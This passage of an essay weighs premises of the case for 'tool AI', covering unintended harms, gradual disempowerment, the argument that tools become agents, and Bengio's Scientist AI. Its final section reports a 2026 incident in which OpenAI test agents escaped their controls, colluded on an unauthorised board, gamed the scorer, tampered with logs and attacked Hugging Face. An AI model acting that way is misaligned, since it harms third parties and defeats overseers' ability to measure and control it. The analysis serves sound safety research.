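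On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now Anthropic can't supply the department's contracts, but other agencies may use Claude.

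Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, still calls the company a supply chain risk. In a television interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described go beyond the two restrictions in the California case.

One supplier's refusal is a weak check when the customer can buy from others. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. But employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If enough engineers at every supplier refused the same work, a government would struggle to replace them, at least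 until AI could do their jobs.

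## Harm that nobody intended

P2, the premise that a human chooses every harm, is harder to defend when nobody is seeking something at other people's expense, as attackers, rival governments and would-be dictators do. An obedient system might carry out an instruction in a way its controller didn't foresee. People might trust its output when it is wrong, or a society might come to depend on such systems so heavily that it could no longer change course.

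### Instructions carried out as given

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to cut the cost of its grain reserve. The system recommends smaller stores and faster deliveries, which save money in every ordinary year. Then harvests fail in several countries at once, the deliveries stop, and people starve. The system did what the government asked, and the officials who read and approved its plan didn't intend to cause a famine.

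*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this kind of problem as a gap between the score that the system maximises and a plan's true score by the controller's own standards. If the two scores never differ by more than ε for any plan, the plan the system picks can be at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because the system's score can be at most ε too low for the best plan and at most ε too high for the chosen one. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the scores differ by at most 3 points, the chosen plan is at most 6 points worse than the best.

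The guarantee holds only if the limit on the error applies to every plan the system could pick. If officials checked their measure of the grain reserve against twenty ordinary years, they would find a small error, because the consequence it omits appears only in a famine. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a small average error gives little assurance if the evaluation leaves out severe outcomes.

Searching through more plans can make the winning plan's score less trustworthy. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the measure adds a normally distributed random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring plan will look about 8 points better than it is if there are 10 plans, and about 16 points better if there are 1,000. The controller loses nothing in this example, because the plans are equally good. But in practice, a measure may overrate a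 plan because it omits whatever makes the plan dangerous.

Rejecting every surprising plan would be a poor solution, since a surprising plan may be exactly what the controller needed.

The strongest objection is that people notice bad results and change the plan. The history of refrigerants partly supports this. In the 1930s manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons because, unlike earlier refrigerants, they were neither very poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Nobody wanted the damage, and no conflict caused it. People corrected the mistake, but it took them about half a century, and they had that much time because the damage built up slowly.

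The objection holds for most misread instructions, because their effects are local, visible and reversible. It is weaker when the harm comes late and all at once, or when many governments adopt similar plans on the advice of the same few models. No AI system's advice has yet caused a catastrophe in this way, but engineers should plan for the possibility.

### Predictions that make themselves true

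A forecast can do harm even if it is accurate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound before.

Suppose a bank's customers all trust an AI system to forecast whether the bank will fail. If it puts the risk at 5%, few people withdraw their money, and the bank fails with a probability of 5%. If it puts the risk at 99%, nearly everyone withdraws their money, and the bank fails with a probability of 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that makes failure unlikely.

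A common scoring method even favours the other. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast *q*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q)$$

The expected squared error is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, so a system that took its own influence into account would score better by ruining the bank. Many forecasting programs don't take their influence into account, just as Google Maps doesn't account for how its display affects drivers. But developers who repeatedly kept whichever version had scored best could end up with a system that does by accident.

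Stuart Armstrong, who argued in 2012 that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent, later proposed a remedy: an oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. It works like this:

1. A random device decides whether people will see the oracle's next answer. Usually they will.
2. If they see it, the oracle gets no score for that answer.
3. On the rare occasions when they don't, a machine seals the answer, waits for the event, and scores the answer against what happened.

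Only sealed answers are scored, so the oracle scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction. If the bank's customers would have stayed calm without a forecast, the oracle outputs 5%.

The drawback of this remedy is that each answer describes a world in which the answer had no effect. If asked how many people an epidemic will kill, the oracle predicts how many would die without its warning. That is useful to a health ministry, as long as officials understand what the number means. The method doesn't work for plans, since nobody can observe the side effects of a plan that stays sealed. It also assumes that no similar oracle is publishing its answers to the same question. If one is, sealing this oracle's answer won't stop the bank's customers from panicking.

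A sceptic can fairly reply that few forecasts have this much influence, that central banks can lend to a sound bank during a run, and that many warnings prevent what they predict. That is a good answer for a single bank, whose failure would be nowhere near a catastrophe anyway. It would be weaker if most investors relied on the same model and it made similar forecasts about hundreds of banks.

### Mistakes that people trust

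In these examples, people act on advice that does what they asked for, but they may also act on advice that is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which users miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice they have good reason to accept.

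In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people rely too much or too little on an algorithm's advice. Their survey experiment covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft in a national security scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

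The experiment may not show how people behave when lives are at stake, because nobody dies if a survey participant misidentifies an aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came somewhat closer in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is the best evidence for the objection that training can solve the problem. But the cadets were volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on a survey, and the researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference.

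Better software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system is wrong once in 100 cases and its users catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2 mistakes get through in every 1,000 cases. An improved version is wrong once in 500 cases, but its users now trust it and catch only 10% of the mistakes, so about 1.8 get through in every 1,000 cases, almost as many as before.

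Military accidents show that people can trust automated systems too much or too little, so telling them to distrust machines is no solution. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to the automated identification system and partly to an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

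The best-known case of a human check that worked is a Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported that the warning was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov said afterwards he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even.

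Petrov's decision may not have prevented a war, since he couldn't have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have judged the alarm false. His check was valuable because he had grounds for doubt that didn't come from the satellites. Keeping a human involved doesn't provide such grounds if that person sees only the system's own summary. The case also counts against a literal reading of P2. If Soviet leaders had retaliated against an attack that never happened, they would have chosen to launch, but nobody would have chosen the error that led them to do it.

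A human check also takes time, and Petrov had several minutes. Staff on duty at the trading firm Knight Capital couldn't keep up on the morning of 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of the firm's eight servers, so orders sent there activated a disused program. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but the part that counted completed trades no longer worked with it, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. Automatic emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

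This software had no goals, made no plans, and was an even simpler tool than a chatbot. But the harm was recoverable. Investors rescued the firm within days, its shareholders bore most of the loss, and the stock market carried on. A good check can be automatic, since a preset limit on losses would have stopped the program much sooner than any human could.

The objection that people correct errors therefore holds where somebody can undo the damage, as with most trades, or where an automatic limit stops it early. It fails for irreversible actions such as a missile launch, where safety depends on a reviewer with independent information and enough time to use it. Competitors have reasons to shorten that time.

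### Dependence that grows slowly

People could also lose control without any dramatic error. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no system tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
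2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence comes from the fact that these institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
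6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to support themselves.

The second step matters most. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers can spend because somebody pays them to work. Wages and other payments for labour have accounted for about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments also need people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which need less from their citizens and often give them less say in government.

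Fixing a problem in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The warning signs might also come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete.

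Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are now but have little influence over where the economy or the government is heading. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because other uses of those resources pay better.

#### Whether the machines need aims

Kulveit and colleagues say that none of this requires deliberate action by AI, only that individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Managers who replace departments with software want to cut costs, not to end human influence. P2 is therefore true of each decision but not of their combined result. Chin likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. He thinks much of the remedy lies outside the software, in making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

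Some of the more extreme possibilities that Kulveit and colleagues mention do go beyond tool AI, such as systems that effectively own themselves and a culture that AI systems produce mainly for each other. If every system is a tool, some human controls it and receives the profits. A critic can reply that humanity as a whole hasn't lost power in that case, and that the danger is concentrated power, since a few owners have taken it from everybody else.

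Competition might leave the owners with little choice. A company whose directors review every decision could lose to one whose directors let the software decide. The owners would still have the right to give instructions, but any instruction except "make money" might put them out of business. Kulveit and colleagues cite the precedent of the English landed aristocracy, whose property didn't preserve its power during the Industrial Revolution. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. A monopolist, or a government without serious rivals, could also give other instructions and survive. So the argument that *everyone* loses control holds only if competition stays intense for a long time, and if competition ends, the owners are the main danger.

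#### Many small harms and one large one

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route, called *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with *decisive* risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Her standard example of decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

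Her illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Hackers can get into ordinary household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this ends civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause a financial crash, which causes riots. Governments can't organise a response because their citizens no longer believe them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

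No system in Kasirzadeh's example needs aims of its own, because human attackers could supply them. But it is hardly an example of harm without conflict, since someone orchestrates the cyberattack and others develop biological weapons and fight wars. Her definition is broader than the example and requires only a trigger, which could be a solar storm or a faulty software update.

| Route | What happens | Does it need AI with its own aims? | Does it need human conflict? |
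|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk (the paperclip maximiser) | One very capable system quickly takes control | It needs an agent that pursues its goal without limit, even if a human set the goal | No |
| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society until a trigger causes collapse | No | Not by definition, but the 2040 scenario includes plenty |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people, who lose influence over them | No | No |

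Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier ones, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why nobody could recover from it. Most economies were growing again within a year or two of the first lockdowns. The accumulative route makes a civilisation-scale catastrophe easier to imagine, but showing that it would be permanent needs a separate argument.

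#### Losing control without a disaster

A permanent loss of human influence over the future counts as existential, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous, with no disaster beforehand. If *E* is any existential outcome and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then

$$P(E)=P(C)\,P(E\mid C)+P(E\text{ and not }C)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4% and that one catastrophe in ten leads to an existential outcome. Catastrophes then contribute 0.4% to existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total risk is 1.4%, and someone who looked only for catastrophes would miss most of it.

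Sienicki and Sienicki consider a loss of meaningful influence permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting it back. Delegating decisions to machines doesn't meet this demanding test, because people delegate all the time and can later change their minds. Even long dependence on machines doesn't prove that nobody can end it.

Kulveit and colleagues' best reason for expecting the harm to be permanent is that strikes, tax revolts and other ways of correcting institutions would lose their force once those institutions no longer needed people. That could plausibly make recovery difficult, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible everywhere and forever.

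Jedlička makes the strongest objection, that people and institutions would adapt. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, their scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, political movements, and the many times people have rejected or redirected a technology. He thinks this makes their forecasts rather unlikely.

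The criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the public and the law, and that a country which held back might fall behind its rivals. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

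How much a society can rely on adaptation depends mostly on when it begins. Workers, taxpayers and voters have a lot of leverage while institutions still need them, so a society that acted early could probably keep control. But early on, wages may be rising and public services improving, and few people will want to give that up to prevent a loss they can't yet see.

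## Whether a tool stays a tool

P4 is the premise that a system people build as a tool stays a tool. It could fail in two ways. People could connect the system to software or machines that let it act, which would make it an instruction-following agent whose goals still come from a controller. Or the system could start pursuing goals nobody gave it, which is misalignment. Only misalignment would bring back the usual fear of AI with its own goals, but a misaligned system that can act has many more opportunities to do harm than one that can only answer questions.

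### Why a company would remove the human

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. The essay is about what people will choose to build and buy, so neither reason requires a tool to want anything, despite the title.

One reason is that agents are worth more than tools because they act. Drivers want to arrive, preferably without having to drive, and directions are only a means to that. Gwern also mentions YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from rewards. The new system still only recommended videos, but it learned from how people reacted to its recommendations, unlike Google Maps in Karnofsky's example.

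Agents are also faster. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a company's decision takes an hour, 55 minutes for the machine and 5 for a human reviewer. Removing the reviewer would save only 8% of the time. If the machine improves until its part takes 1 minute, removing the reviewer would cut the total from 6 minutes to 1, making each decision six times as fast. With the reviewer, no further improvement in the machine can bring the total below 5 minutes. So as the machine gets faster, the company gains more speed by removing the reviewer.

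A company could hire more reviewers to work in parallel. That helps when the decisions are separate, but not when each one has to wait for the one before, as in trading or a long programming task. It also costs money, since reviewing a thousand decisions a day at 5 minutes each would take about ten full-time reviewers.

The reviewers are worth their wages if the mistakes they prevent would cost the company more. Suppose one unreviewed decision in 1,000 goes wrong, each mistake costs the company $10,000, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes. Each review then saves $5 on average, about what five minutes of a reviewer's time might cost. If a mistake cost $1 million, each review would save $500. So companies will probably keep humans longer in jobs where mistakes are most expensive, and Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But a company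 counts only the losses it expects to bear itself, and a catastrophe would mostly harm strangers, so the company has much less reason to pay for checks against one.

People may also stop being useful as a check. In "advanced chess", where humans compete with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including mouse slips, were increasingly deciding games by about 2007, and the humans now mostly prepare openings. Chess suits machines unusually well, because the rules never change and the program has full information about the board. A reviewer who has information the machine lacks, as Petrov did in 1983, remains useful for longer.

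### Whether agents learn more

Gwern's other argument is that agents become more intelligent, because they can choose their data, how long to compute and which experiments to run.

Suppose a system has to find a new material's melting point, to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each experiment shows whether the material melts at one temperature. A plan fixed in advance would need about 1,000 experiments, one for nearly every degree. A system that chooses each temperature after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees, halve the remaining range each time, and finish in ten experiments. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

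Some useful data is scarce until a system searches for it. A recording of a robot arm moving at random would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had not appeared in any human game.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. The proof doesn't address safety, which is usually why people prefer tools.

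The argument about intelligence also depends on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern counts a translation program's choice of which words to focus on, and a network's choice of how many steps to spend on a hard question, as actions. Such choices can make a system more intelligent without giving it any influence outside the computer. Even physical experiments don't require the system to act. It could recommend testing 500 degrees to a chemist, who would run the furnace and report the result. Relying on the chemist mainly adds delay, so for experiments like this one the argument about intelligence reduces to the argument about speed. The delay matters little if each experiment takes a day anyway, but nobody could have approved every move AlphaGo played against itself.

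### When the best advice is to let the tool act

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might also advise its controller to turn it into an agent. Suppose a controller asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The AI is also one of the controller's resources, and it may be better than any employee at carrying out the plan. For almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan could therefore be to make the AI an agent with that goal. This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the software into an automated system, or lead the controller to follow the AI's advice so regularly that the human no longer made any difference.

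In a comment on *Tools want to become agents*, one reader objects that a tool does a limited task and stops, just as Google Maps doesn't give a route to Timbuktu to somebody who asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply is that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be one that turns it into an agent. Another reply is a concession that the real question is how far this toy example applies to real systems.

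Armstrong goes too far when he concludes that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent. A system can rank a plan highest without wanting anyone to adopt it. But the argument doesn't depend on a motive. Suppose a hospital asks a tool how to shorten its waiting lists, and the tool recommends that the hospital let it book appointments directly instead of suggesting them to staff. The advice may be honest and sensible, and the hospital has good reason to take it. Another commenter asks how anyone will stop people from giving a tool more and more agency when each small addition looks sensible by itself. That seems a better argument against P4 than Armstrong's, since it doesn't require a superintelligent planner.

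### Could tools compete?

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagrees with the economic forecast. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services", in which general intelligence comes from many AI services rather than a single agent. In Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that tools for narrow fields will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

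A battery company, for example, could use one service to propose materials, a second to simulate them and a third to plan safety tests, with its staff deciding what to do after each stage. Specialised services might be cheaper and easier to test than one system that did everything. But someone has to connect them, and if a program passes each service's output straight to the next, the services may plan and act as a single system, like the automated company in Carlsmith's example. To keep them a set of tools, people have to review the output at each stage, and the argument about speed applies to every review. Three five-minute reviews would add 15 minutes to a job the services might finish in a few minutes.

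The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about intelligence rather than economics. He accepts that people will build agents and that they will be useful, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human involved. He claims that training a system to predict a fixed body of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. In his example, GPT-3.5, about 99.9% of the computation went into training a model to predict the next piece of existing text. A light additional stage then turned it into a useful chatbot.

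GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), so the share is probably lower for newer models. Still, the example gives good reason to think that a passive predictor can be highly intelligent. But it doesn't support P4, because if the predictor accounts for nearly all the cost, anyone who has one can probably afford to turn it into an agent.

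### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the most developed attempt to design a very capable system that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, so each answer comes with a probability. Scientists could use it for research, companies to check what their AI agents propose to do, and AI researchers to design more capable systems safely.

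Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to the way developers train today's models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human drives, and then receive rewards for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a training and deployment process that should avoid both problems:

1. **Separating facts from claims.** Software rewrites the training data so that "X is true" and "somebody claimed X" are different statements. An article saying that a pill cures baldness becomes a record that a certain writer made this claim on a certain date. The software reserves the form of a fact for things like direct measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.
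2. **Predicting.** The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. For a hard question, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, rather like the steps of an argument. The predictor judges each of them, and people can inspect the result.
3. **Ignoring consequences in training.** The training score depends only on a fixed set of data and the system's starting assumptions. Developers never reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another version, because of what happened when people used its answers.
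4. **Checking answers before release.** Separate code asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is above a set limit, the code withholds the answer.

For example, if the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it, releasing the answer roughly triples the odds. If the limit were a doubling, the code would withhold the answer.

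The third step is the most important for P4. Unlike a chatbot, Scientist AI should fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency even when the test includes its training, because users' reactions to its answers don't affect that training. It can still predict the effects of its answers. For the bank that fails if enough people expect it to, either a 5% or a 99% forecast of failure could prove accurate. The separate code would then choose between them using a rule that people had written and could check.

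#### How strong the safety argument is

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a bound that amounts to

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. As a made-up example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

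Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a harmful plan needed 20 such errors, and each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 20 occurring would be one in 10<sup>40</sup>. But a predictor that contained a hidden planner would not make independent errors. They argue that nothing in training rewards such a planner, so *C* should stay small as well. That assumption about training is plausible, but only experiments could confirm it. They also accept that the system might have beliefs it cannot express in words, which inspection would miss. Their paper sets requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but does not supply a finished method.

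#### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero plans to spend the money on computing infrastructure in Canada, an office in Berlin and more researchers.

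So far, LawZero has mostly produced theory and some experiments on existing models. In one experiment described on its research page, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often say where. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' agents. Until then, nobody can say whether a predictor built this way would be as capable as its competitors. Some critics worry that the predictor will arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are very expensive to match.

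### Who could stop others from adding agency

Somebody else could still build an agent around an honest predictor, as they could around any system that only answers questions. A short program could ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, then ask again. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees "do not preclude" this kind of use, and they leave deliberate misuse outside their argument. LawZero is itself working in this direction. Its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes "agentic extensions" as part of LawZero's current research.

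A developer could keep the predictor on its own servers and allow outsiders only to send it questions. The developer could apply its guardrail to every answer and look for customers who seem to be using the predictor to run an agent. Such customers would be hard to identify, because a scientist might also ask a long series of questions about what different actions would cause. This protection fails if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it, since the guardrail is separate code that anyone with a copy can delete.

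Licences and laws could forbid customers from building agents on the predictor. They would deter most companies, but not criminals or a hostile government. The developer's leaders could also change their minds. Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", according to Fortune (2026), and LawZero has set up a prominent board partly for this reason. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI should be part of a wider system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

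*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) suggests that developers and regulators could also require a human to authenticate an agent's consequential actions, such as large payments and legal registrations. A bank with this rule would protect its customers whichever model the agent used, but systems without the rule would remain unprotected. Somebody would also have to decide which actions were consequential.

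All these measures depend on people maintaining them. Scientist AI may be a way to build a tool that doesn't become an agent on its own, but P4 would also require that people not turn it into one.

### From reading to acting

The best evidence on what people do with their models comes from Stein's study, which the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford supported. It covers "agent tools", Stein's term for small pieces of software that let an AI system do things like search a database or send an email. These tools are not AI systems themselves.

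Stein searched public collections for software that follows the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting AI to other programs. After removing duplicates and mistakes, Stein had 19,388 packages containing 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the system, such as a file or a bank balance). Fourteen experts checked 100 classifications each and agreed with about 80% of them.

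Among the 3,854 packages with download figures, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among packages from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Only 36% of the published agent tools were action tools, so developers were downloading them much more often than other tools, relative to the number available. The number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

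The download figures show only that people installed the packages, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study also had to count each installation as one use of every agent tool in the package. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other computing work. Because the standard exists to connect AI to other software, the data can't show how many people are content with a chatbot that only answers questions.

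AI that can act also doesn't always have much autonomy. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. Even so, the study is good evidence against P4 as a general prediction. The same model can be a tool in one program and an agent in another, and many developers choose to let it act.

### The attack on Hugging Face

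None of this shows that agents will depart from their instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI says a model it used only internally was mainly responsible.

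*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. About 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

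#### An instruction pursued too far

On one reading, the agents were still doing what they had been told. Before its full report, OpenAI said they had acted without malicious intent and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. That motive makes sense only because of the test, and it doesn't suggest a wish for money, survival or power.

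If this reading is right, P1 survives because the agents' only goal was the one OpenAI gave them, but P2 fails because nobody at OpenAI chose to attack another company. People did make the choices that allowed the attack. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and it missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists a finding that the company's ordinary production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. A defender of tools could conclude that the agents needed better supervision rather than different goals.

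#### An aim that OpenAI did not set

On the other reading, the agents were pursuing a high score at the expense of the task. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack, and cheating makes that measurement worthless. They also tried to tamper with logs, which is hard to describe as helping the people running the test. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. That looks more like a learned habit than one misunderstood instruction.

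A commenter on the LessWrong post about the investigation also points out that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. So the others are unlikely to have gone ahead simply because no model of this kind could tell that the attack was wrong.

The two readings differ less than they seem to. A student who steals exam answers is pursuing a good mark, as the school told them to, but the school wanted them to learn the subject. Similarly, OpenAI did not intend the agents to pursue a fraudulent score, so doing so counts as misalignment. But the agents may have had no goal beyond the test, so the incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own.

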